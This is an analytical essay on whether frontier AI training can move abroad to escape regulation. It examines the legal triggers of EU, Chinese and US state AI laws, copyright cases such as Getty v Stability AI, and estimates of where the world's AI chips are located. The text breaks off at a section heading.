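# Whether frontier AI training can move to escape regulation: the limits set by where compute is

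## What it would mean to relocate frontier training

Frontier training means training an AI model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time. A few companies, most of them American, do it in data centres filled with specialised chips. Governments that consider strict rules for this work often hear the objection that the companies will train in a country with lighter rules.

In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI told the British government that developers choose where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance, and that expensive compliance requirements would give them a reason to train elsewhere. OpenAI was asking for a broad copyright exception at the time, so it had something to gain from the warning. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that developers often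 train where copyright law is most flexible, but calls the evidence on how copyright affects British AI development "limited and uncertain". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, adds that the country's limited market size could leave it open to "regulatory flight".

Others reply that frontier training has nowhere to go, because the large stocks of chips are in the United States and a few partner states, and the US government has a say over who else gets them. On this view, a company can still take advantage of differences between countries' rules when deciding where to offer a model, but has little room to do so when deciding where to train one. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, goes furthest. It argues that the US executive branch could easily block a frontier company's departure and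 probably would, which would also undermine the threat of leaving as leverage against regulation.

The two sides do not always mean the same thing by relocating training. It can mean shipping chips abroad or renting chips located there, and the difference is hard to see without some idea of how developers make a model.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is a neural network whose weights, a huge set of numbers, turn an input such as a question into an output. Training searches for good values for those weights. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text and software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over billions of examples. Later stages use narrower data or human rankings of the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that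 scored well. Frontier training includes both pretraining and these later stages. A training run is one such process, carried out on a particular set of machines.

"Compute" means both the computing power used for training and the chips that supply it. A single chip is far too slow for a frontier training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 3,000 years, for a run of that size. Twenty thousand such chips working perfectly in step would need about two months. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed, so the run would take longer.

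Chips that share a training run are all adjusting the same model, so they must keep exchanging results. A group of AI chips networked closely enough to do this is called a cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, define the word more loosely, so that a cluster could span several sites, but they note that developers typically keep the chips together in large data centres because communicating over distance is less efficient. By their figures, eight H100s in their housing use 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000-chip system that Amazon had recently announced would use more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

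The people who run the training don't need to be near the data center. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development happens on rented chips that developers reach remotely.

Deployment means putting a working model to use. Internal deployment is use within the company that made the model, for instance by its programmers or researchers, and it can begin well before the public hears of the model. External deployment is use by customers. Release means making the model available outside the company, either as a hosted service or as weights that anyone can download. The stages overlap, since a company may keep training a model that it already uses or sells.

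Inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs, has different computing needs from training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, although serving millions of users takes many copies and therefore many chips. Because a model's weights are a file, a company can train the model in one country and run it in another.

### Arbitrage as a game

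Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to do something so that a lighter rule applies, while keeping the benefits of doing it. A company that escapes a country's rules by giving up all its customers there loses some of those benefits, and may lose more than it would by complying.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which regulators and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company either complies, adapting its product to the local rules, or evades them. If the company evades them, the regulator can tolerate this or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws. A company is more likely to comply when evading the rules would cost more than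 complying, or when it expects the regulator to step up enforcement.

Moving abroad helps a developer escape regulation only if the regulator cannot reach it there. The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent such escapes by covering some providers established outside the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the Act, cites earlier work in which Lancieri and co-authors interpret this coverage as a way to stop developers from escaping the Act by relocating themselves or their models. The study argues that some ways around the Act remain.

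Governments also compete with each other, and the country with lighter rules is not always small. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety and transparency measures, may have encouraged companies to shift operations into the United States. Lancieri's journal article *AI regulation* (2025) describes a trade-off that governments and companies face between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit those differences. If every country applies its own rules to everything within its reach, companies may have to build separate products for separate markets and lose economies of scale.

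The game leaves "operations" as a single thing that a company can shift. For training that is too coarse.

### Four kinds of relocation

The most literal kind of relocation is to ship existing chips to another country and install them there. Redwood Research estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions of chips, whereas chip smugglers often deal in batches of a few thousand. Taking controlled chips out of the United States also counts as an export under American law, even if the company doesn't sell them.

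A company could instead leave its chips where they are and build its next data centre abroad. Over time, this may matter more than moving existing chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months, and at anything like that pace larger clusters soon overtake a leading one. OpenAI told the British government that its planned $500 billion Stargate project, which is new construction, could go ahead in the United States because American copyright law has exceptions, including fair use, that protect AI development.

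A developer can also move only the training workload, without moving any chips or employees, by renting computing power abroad and sending its data and instructions there. Stability AI is based in London but says that all of its training takes place outside the United Kingdom, according to *Permission to Learn* by Onward, a British think tank. Onward blames the uncertainty of British copyright law. Distance from customers is less of an obstacle for training than for inference, since no user is waiting for a reply. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on the role of poorer countries in AI governance, makes that point and also reports that developers had so far preferred to run large training jobs close to their main offices.

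Finally, the company itself could move abroad. Reincorporating in another country would do little to free it from the US government, because the government would still have power over a company that rents from American cloud providers. Redwood Research therefore considers a move complete only when the chips, employees, money and intellectual property have all left, and it compares the likely shock to that of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

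A company can move its legal home and its training separately. It could re-register in Singapore and go on training in the same building in Texas, or keep its headquarters in San Francisco and train everything in Norway. Whether either move takes it outside a given law depends on that law's territorial trigger, the fact that brings an activity under a country's law. The trigger might be where the training happens, where the company sells the model, or who owns the developer.

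Displacement differs from relocation in that AI development shifts to rivals in other countries without any company moving. If strict American rules slowed American developers and a Chinese developer took the lead, much of what opponents of the rules had warned about would happen without any chips moving. Proof that clusters cannot move would therefore not answer their objection.

### The case for governing compute

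The argument that training cannot move draws heavily on a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that compute is easier for governments to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to take back. Compute is physical, so it can be detected, measured and withheld, and its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies.

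Computing power is detectable because a large cluster fills an industrial building and draws megawatts of power, though a state might hide one underground, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and no one else can use computing power that is already in use. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations a second each performs. Its supply chain is also very concentrated. At the time, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market in designing data-centre graphics chips.

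None of this means that training must stay where it is. Sastry and colleagues listed evasion and circumvention among the problems with governing compute, and they warned that training spread over many data centres could become harder to detect if it became practical. The relocation argument combines their four properties of compute with the geography of facilities and suppliers. If frontier training needs huge and visible facilities, the parts come from a few suppliers, and one government has leverage over those suppliers, then no company can quietly set up somewhere else.

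They also argued that regulators need to keep control of training. In their view, rules on deployment alone would not be enough to address the worst risks, because copies of a model can run on modest hardware where nobody will find them, thieves can steal the weights, and a dangerous model may do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied on the belief that ever-larger pretraining runs are the main route to better models, and recent events had undermined that belief. If more of a model's ability comes from work after pretraining, an argument about the location of one giant pretraining run leaves out part of what a developer might move abroad.

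The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government soon rescinded, sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips, with eighteen in the most favoured tier. The research firm Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that one aim was to concentrate the compute for training large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The rule also required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

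### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Moving training would change which rules apply. Copyright is the obvious example, because the law of the country where the copying happens normally governs it, as the UK government explains. A law that turns on where a company sells its model would work differently. *Which laws depend on where a model is trained* tests this premise.
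2. Most frontier compute is in the United States and a few partner states. *Where the world's AI compute is and who controls it* has the national shares, and it separates the country where a chip stands from the country of its owner.
3. Nobody can quickly move that compute or rebuild it elsewhere. This is a matter of engineering, electricity and construction time, and belongs to *How hard it is to move or rebuild a training cluster*.
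4. US export controls, the American rules on sending advanced chips and related technology abroad, stop others from building frontier clusters without permission. *US chip export controls and Chinese training abroad* tests this against the developers with the strongest reason to get round them.
5. Where Washington does give permission, American control comes with the chips. *The Gulf data centres* takes up the largest test of this.
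6. The company itself cannot leave. *Whether an American developer could leave* examines the legal powers that Redwood Research relies on, and displacement along with them.

The conclusion is that arbitrage remains possible mostly in deployment and release.

The first premise explains why a developer would want to move, and the other five describe the obstacles to moving. If the first premise were false for some law, a developer would gain nothing under that law by training abroad. The conclusion would still hold, but for a reason unrelated to chips.

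Different obstacles also affect different kinds of relocation. Slow construction hinders shipping existing chips or building new clusters, but not moving a workload to an existing data centre. The argument that a workload can't easily move therefore depends on where the chips are and on the conditions Washington attaches to them. For a company that wants to change its nationality, the sixth premise is the first obstacle, and the others matter only if it plans to train at the frontier afterwards.

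*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI at the point of inference, offers some early support for this conclusion. It rates sixteen of twenty such mechanisms as usable by a single country, from licences for each deployment to limits on how fast customers can send requests. But it also notes that a country's authority stops at its border, so a determined actor can relocate inference instead of complying. *Deployment and release decisions* covers how companies have used that freedom.

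## Which laws depend on where a model is trained

Most laws on frontier AI apply because of where the developer sells the model, rather than where it trains it, so they would still apply if the developer trained in Norway or Abu Dhabi instead of Texas. Older laws, especially copyright, depend more on where training happens, and a future law that restricted training itself might too.

### Five territorial triggers

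A law can apply to a company because of its place of establishment, where it has its registered office or main operations. The objection that strict rules will drive training away depends on the assumption that the law applies according to the country where training happens. The EU AI Act uses place of establishment for deployers, its term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, lists deployers located in the Union and companies elsewhere whose systems produce output that people use in the Union.

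Product law usually depends on where a company offers its goods. A toy maker in Vietnam must meet European safety standards for the toys it sells in Europe, and moving the factory to Mexico would not change that.

Building permits, electricity rules and American export licences for chips depend on where the chips are. Training normally happens in the same place, but these laws can also apply where no training is happening. An air permit for a data centre's gas turbines applies whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions, and it still applies after a developer moves its training run to another building.

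Finally, a law can depend on the nationality of the developer's owners. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has barred American investors from many deals with Chinese-owned companies that train models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, wherever the training takes place.

Legislators often combine triggers. If they join them with "or", a developer has to avoid every one of them to stay outside the law.

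### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether they are in the Union or another country. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include every frontier language model. Their providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but a copy of *Article 2 Scope* that carries a notice of the amendment has the same wording on foreign providers.

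This test does not depend on where a model is trained. A company that trained in Brazil and sold in Finland would owe the general-purpose model duties in full. It would also need an authorised representative in Europe, a role the law firm Freshfields describes in its account of the Act's territorial scope. The duties would largely not apply to a company that trained in Finland but sold only in Brazil.

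Copyright was harder for the EU's legislators, because copyright law normally applies only within the territory that made it. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works to which they have lawful access and mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A developer could avoid the opt-outs by copying works in a country that doesn't recognise them. Freshfields describes the AI Act's copyright passages as an apparent attempt to prevent a "race to the bottom" in training. Under recital 106 (European Commission, *Recital 106*), any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs, wherever the copying took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* reads this as covering data mining in countries with laxer requirements.

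The recital gives rightsholders less than it seems to, because recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot create a duty on their own, and the binding article on copyright policies doesn't mention foreign training. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) puts this gap at the centre of the dispute between rightsholders and AI companies. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, checks that a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training content, but doesn't check the data work by work. Existing law still governs copyright enforcement. If a Texan developer ignored the opt-out of a photographer in Lyon, the photographer could therefore complain to the AI Office, but the AI Act doesn't make copying in Texas an infringement of French copyright.

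China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, with no exception for models trained abroad. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company launching a model to the public in Shanghai would have the same duties whether it trained the model in Malaysia or Guizhou. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, and a service that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other agencies block it.

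### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as sharing one template, and their definitions are nearly identical. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model. It counts as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

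None of these definitions mentions a place, which closes some loopholes. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining in Texas and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning in Abu Dhabi would still have trained a frontier model. Setting up an Emirati subsidiary with no revenue wouldn't help much either, because the parent's revenue counts.

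The laws differ in what ties a developer to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, has no territorial clause. Courts would therefore have to decide how far it applies to a company with no office, staff or customers in California, and they generally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct elsewhere. California's separate law on training data, by contrast, explicitly applies when a developer makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, according to the digest at the head of SB 53.

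A US state can set conditions on what companies sell there. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California keep its ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. None of this is likely to matter for a developer headquartered in San Francisco.

New York's legislators were more careful to limit their law to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this narrower scope may help the law withstand legal challenges. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier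 AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law uses the word "developed", so training a model in the state is one way to come under it. A company that trained a model in Buffalo and had no users in New York would be covered, but could avoid the law by training in Ohio instead. Moving the training would not exempt a company with customers in New York. It might not exempt a company whose engineers designed the training run in a Manhattan office either, since that is plausibly development "in part" in the state.

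The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) falls between the other two. It has no general clause on scope, but from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor begin in 2028.

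A federal law could override all three, but Congress does not appear to have passed one as of early October 2026. In March, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the states as leading "in the absence of federal legislation". President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions as recent background to the New York law. Such an order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it cannot repeal the state's law.

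By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if a state agency has approved it. Illinois accepts only a standard that also requires independent audits.

### Copyright and the Getty case

Where a model is trained matters far more in copyright law. In January 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London, alleging that the company had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, its image generator. Stability AI replied that the training had run on cloud servers outside the United Kingdom, where British copyright law does not apply.

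Stability AI tried to have the training claim dismissed before trial, but in December 2023 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith let it proceed because the evidence about where the model was trained was incomplete. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025, having found no evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures infringes British copyright.

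Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, and that Stability AI had broken the law by bringing it into Britain. If the court had agreed, the place of training would have mattered much less, because offering a model in Britain could infringe copyright even if the developer trained it in Oregon. The judge rejected the argument in November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but found that this model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermark.

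Whether a model can itself be an infringing copy remains open. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and a week after her ruling the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that language models which had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. The facts differed, because Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. But if higher courts follow the Munich approach, training abroad will protect developers much less, at least for works that their models can reproduce.

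A developer also makes copies before a training run starts, while it is collecting and cleaning the data. In the American case *Bartz v Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about the pirated copies. Training in another country would not have prevented those claims, because they arose from downloading and keeping the books. A company that wants to avoid a country's copyright law has to move its data collection too.

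### Permits and energy rules

The rules for a data centre depend on where it is. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power in an emergency to large new users, those drawing 75 megawatts or more. On-site gas turbines need air permits. In the European Union, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use. The 25-megawatt Amazon system mentioned earlier would be fifty times the European threshold but well below the Texan one.

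A developer that trains elsewhere avoids a location's rules on turbines, cooling water and power lines. These rules may strongly influence where it trains, since a slow permit can delay a whole cluster, but they don't address whether a model is dangerous. The EU AI Act's energy rule applies to providers that sell a model in the EU, who must document the energy used in training wherever they trained it.

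### A run that moves from Texas to Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, revenues well above $500 million and a rented cluster in Texas. It sells access to its models in California and the EU. It trains its next model in Abu Dhabi in a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, using the same staff and a dataset it has already assembled in the United States.

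| Duty | Trigger | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents, summarise risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | Having trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Stays |
| California: publish documentation about training data | Offering the system to Californians | Stays |
| EU: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content, safety duties for the most capable models | Placing the model on the EU market | Stays |
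| New York and Illinois: duties similar to California's, a disclosure statement and, in Illinois, audits | In New York, and for the Illinois filing, developing, deploying or operating the model in the state | Stays if the developer has customers there, and perhaps if it has research staff there |
| China: lawful training data, security assessment | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | Never applied |
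| US copyright: copies made while assembling the data | Copying in the United States | Stays |
| US copyright: copies made during the run | Copying in the United States | Falls away, and Emirati copyright law applies |
| Texas: electricity rules and air permits | Operating the site | Falls away for the new run, but stays for the old site while anyone uses it |

By training in Abu Dhabi, the developer has escaped very little AI regulation. If a critical safety incident occurred during the run, the developer would still have to report it to California within fifteen days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. California's law applies these deadlines to the developer's frontier models and doesn't mention where the models are.

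Moving could even make the copyright position worse. Fair use is a defence under American law, so a developer couldn't rely on it for training in Abu Dhabi, where copyright law has specific exceptions but no general fair-use defence. A company that moved for legal certainty would give up a defence that at least one American court has accepted, and would face a law that few courts have applied to AI training. It would also need American permission for the chips.

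Complying with the state laws also takes fairly little extra work, so developers have less reason to leave. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can put the required information about a new model in the model's system card, which large developers commonly publish anyway.

The company would have to stop offering its models in the EU to escape its duties there. Doing the same in California might not free it from that state's law, because the definition of a frontier developer does not depend on having customers in the state.

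### If a country restricted training itself

The result would be different if a government required a licence for large training runs, capped their size or paused them. Among the state laws, the disclosure requirements in New York and Illinois come closest to such a rule, since a large developer cannot legally develop a frontier model in those states without filing a statement. But filing is more like registering a business than asking for permission. A developer that was refused a licence for a training run would have a much stronger reason to move than one that only had to file a form.

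How much moving helped would depend on what triggers the law. If the law banned training above some number of operations within the country, the developer in the example could escape it by training in Abu Dhabi, provided it could get enough chips there. The first premise of the relocation argument would then be true. If the cap counted only operations inside the country, developers could also stay under it by splitting a run between countries. Legislators could prevent that by counting all the operations used to train a model, wherever they were run, as the three states already do.

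A government could instead forbid its own citizens and companies to train without a licence anywhere in the world. The United States has a similar rule for chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted American citizens and residents from helping China produce advanced chips, even with equipment that isn't American, and some American engineers at Chinese companies stopped work as a result. A developer could not escape such a rule by moving its training run abroad. It would have to become a foreign company, and its American staff would have to leave the company or give up their citizenship.

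A government could also ban the sale of any model trained without a licence, much as California bans the sale of some pork. This could work for a licence or a cap, since most developers want American or European customers. It would work badly for a pause, because a developer could train abroad while the pause lasted, use the model internally to speed up its own research, and start selling it when the ban ended.

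### Whether a law can be enforced against a foreign run

A law that applies to a training run abroad may still be hard to enforce. Californian officials cannot enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government's consent, the records may be abroad, and a fine is hard to collect if the company has no assets in the regulator's country.

The current state laws don't depend on inspecting clusters, so the lack of inspection matters less for them. SB 53 gives California's officials no special power to enter a data centre even in Texas. They rely on the documents developers publish and on penalties for false statements, and they can hear from employees whom the law protects against retaliation. Most of those documents and employees would still be in San Francisco after the move.

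Illinois goes further by requiring developers to give their auditors all the materials they reasonably need, with no exception for materials abroad. It also lets developers insist that auditors review sensitive material on the developers' premises, so auditors might have to travel to the Gulf.

Evidence is a bigger obstacle when a case depends on where the model was trained. Getty had to show that copying happened in Britain, and after more than two years of litigation it could not. The developer and its cloud provider usually hold the technical records of a training run, and neither has much reason to help the other side. The European Commission avoids part of this problem because it can demand documents and test a finished model through its ordinary interface. But testing won't reliably show which books or photographs a model was trained on, so compliance with the copyright policy that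 recital 106 requires is harder to check than the model's behaviour.

European fines against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, have had discouraging results. French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million over its use of Europeans' photographs, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the law applies to it. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it still had not shown that it was complying. But Clearview wasn't selling to European customers, so it had no business there to lose.

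Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale in the EU. California's penalties are much weaker. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. The developer in the example would face the same penalties if it had stayed in Texas.

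The enforcement objection is therefore weak against today's rules when the developer has customers and staff in the places that made them. It would be much more serious for a cap or a pause, because a regulator would have to find out that a foreign run had taken place and how many operations it used, possibly before there was a product to test or withdraw from sale. The regulator would need the cooperation of whoever controlled the chips to do this.

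## Where the world's AI compute is and who controls it

The second premise of the relocation argument is that most frontier compute is in the United States and a few partner states. The figures people cite for this often measure something other than location, such as where manufacturers shipped their chips, who owns them, or who can block further deliveries. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor may belong to an American cloud company that rents it to a Chinese one, which would make it Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The owner may also need the US government's permission to buy more chips.

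### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, drew the first map of public-cloud AI compute by country. In October 2023 they checked the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each cloud region offered. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, and customers choose which region to rent from. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the five chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, together nearly as many as the rest of the world.

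China had the most regions but was well behind in chips. Nine regions had the H100, then the best chip for training. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. American export controls kept the H100 out of China, where most regions relied on the V100, from 2017.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups by what their chips could do. The Compute North was the United States, China and 15 other countries, which had chips suited to training. The Compute South was 13 countries that had only older chips, better suited to inference. The Compute Desert was every other country. Japan was in the North, while Malaysia, which had a single V100 region, was in the South. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, but none offered any of the five chips.

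This method treats a region with fifty chips the same as one with fifty thousand. It also leaves out Google's own chips (TPUs) and clusters that companies build for themselves. Experts the researchers interviewed thought American regions probably had more chips of each type. If so, counting chips would have widened the American lead. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported a follow-up census that found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. The number of host countries had grown only slightly, and part of the growth may come from the census covering a wider range of cloud companies.

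Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, compiled a list of AI computing clusters from company announcements, press reports and similar sources. It estimated each cluster's computing power from its chips or, if those were unknown, its electricity supply. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper reporting these estimates, describes the shares of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal.

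The survey covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), by the Federal Reserve. It leaves out unannounced clusters, and Chinese companies have good reason not to announce theirs. The Federal Reserve uses the same database, and the shares below are calculated from its totals.

| Share of tracked capacity | United States | China | European Union | Everyone else |
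|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 38% | 37% | 8% | 17% |
| December 2023 | 66% | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| December 2024 | 62% | 23% | 3% | 11% |
| July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% | 10% |

The American share in July 2025 is several points below Epoch AI's own figure for May, so the estimate clearly depends on which clusters are included and how their chips are rated. Three and a half years earlier, the United States and China were level, and that larger change is harder to attribute to such choices. Better reporting of American clusters may account for some of it, but the present concentration looks recent.

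These counts combine chips used for frontier training with chips used to answer customers' questions or choose advertisements, so they are only indirect evidence about the premise.

### Other hosts, and the UAE's second place

If the July 2025 figures are roughly right, the "few partner states" in the premise have little of the world's AI compute. The EU had about 4 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon was building for Anthropic. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Malaysia, the Gulf states and all the remaining countries shared about 10 per cent.

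Malaysia's AI compute has grown quickly since then. Compute is usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts about 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, mostly in Johor. That is about 4 per cent of the world's stock at the start of the year, although the world's stock also grew in the meantime. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says Malaysia was on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, but that ranking covers data centres of every kind, many of which have few or no AI chips.

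The Gulf figures need more care, because one reported total for the UAE is larger than a later estimate for the whole world. In August 2025 newspapers reported that the UAE had the second-largest AI computing power in the world, ahead of China. Gulf Today's *UAE secures second place in global 2025 AI rankings* (2025) gave it 23.1 million H100-equivalents, against 39.7 million for the United States, though the newspaper misread the "M" for million as megabytes. Five months later, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million.

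TRG Datacenters, a Texan company, produced the ranking using Epoch AI's cluster survey, according to The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025). The survey also includes planned sites, which it labels as such. It lists a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, at 20 million H100-equivalents, and a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, due in 2029, at 2.5 million. Together they come to 22.5 million, nearly all of the UAE's supposed total. Stargate UAE is also part of the larger campus, so TRG may have counted it twice.

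The other countries follow the same pattern. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives South Korea 5.1 million H100-equivalents and 3 gigawatts of power, exactly the figures in Epoch AI's table for a single planned data centre there. France's 2.4 million matches the sum of four planned French sites, and a site planned by the Indian conglomerate Reliance accounts for almost all of India's 1.2 million.

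TRG's own chip count shows the mistake. It credited the UAE with about 188,000 AI chips, so each would need the computing power of more than 120 H100s to reach the total in the ranking. The best Nvidia chips at the time matched about two and a half. The mismatch probably arose because Epoch AI had estimated the computing power of the Abu Dhabi sites from their planned electricity supply and left the number of chips blank. If all 188,000 chips were real and of the best type, the UAE would have had less than half a million H100-equivalents, or about 3 per cent of the world total in January 2026. The ranking counts announced capacity, so it is not evidence that frontier training could already move to the Gulf.

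### Where the chips went

A survey of clusters depends on what companies choose to announce. Customs records provide a separate check, because most AI chips cross a border between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to this estimate, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

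This is the best current figure for the premise, and it agrees fairly well with the cluster survey even though the two methods have different weaknesses. Customs records have no separate category for AI chips, so the Federal Reserve uses three product codes that cover servers, graphics processors and parts. These codes also include ordinary computer equipment, and they miss some AI hardware that traders declare under other codes. Under those three codes alone, the United States took only about 49 per cent of the world's imports by value in July 2025, while Mexico took 7 per cent. Some of Mexico's imports are parts for servers that it then exports to the United States. Estimating where compute ends up means removing the ordinary equipment and tracing the rest to its final destination, and both steps require judgement.

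Two countries can also classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025, American customs recorded more than twice as much coming from Taiwan under one of the three codes as Taiwan recorded sending to the United States. Under another code, Taiwan's figure was more than four times the American one. The totals for all three codes differed by less than 3 per cent, so in this case both countries recorded the shipments but under different codes.

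China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. It separately estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s were smuggled through 2025, with a wide margin of error. A count that missed all of them would understate China's share of the world's AI compute by three or four percentage points.

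A delivery record doesn't show whether the buyer has installed the chip, passed it on or thrown it away, or who owns or uses it.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

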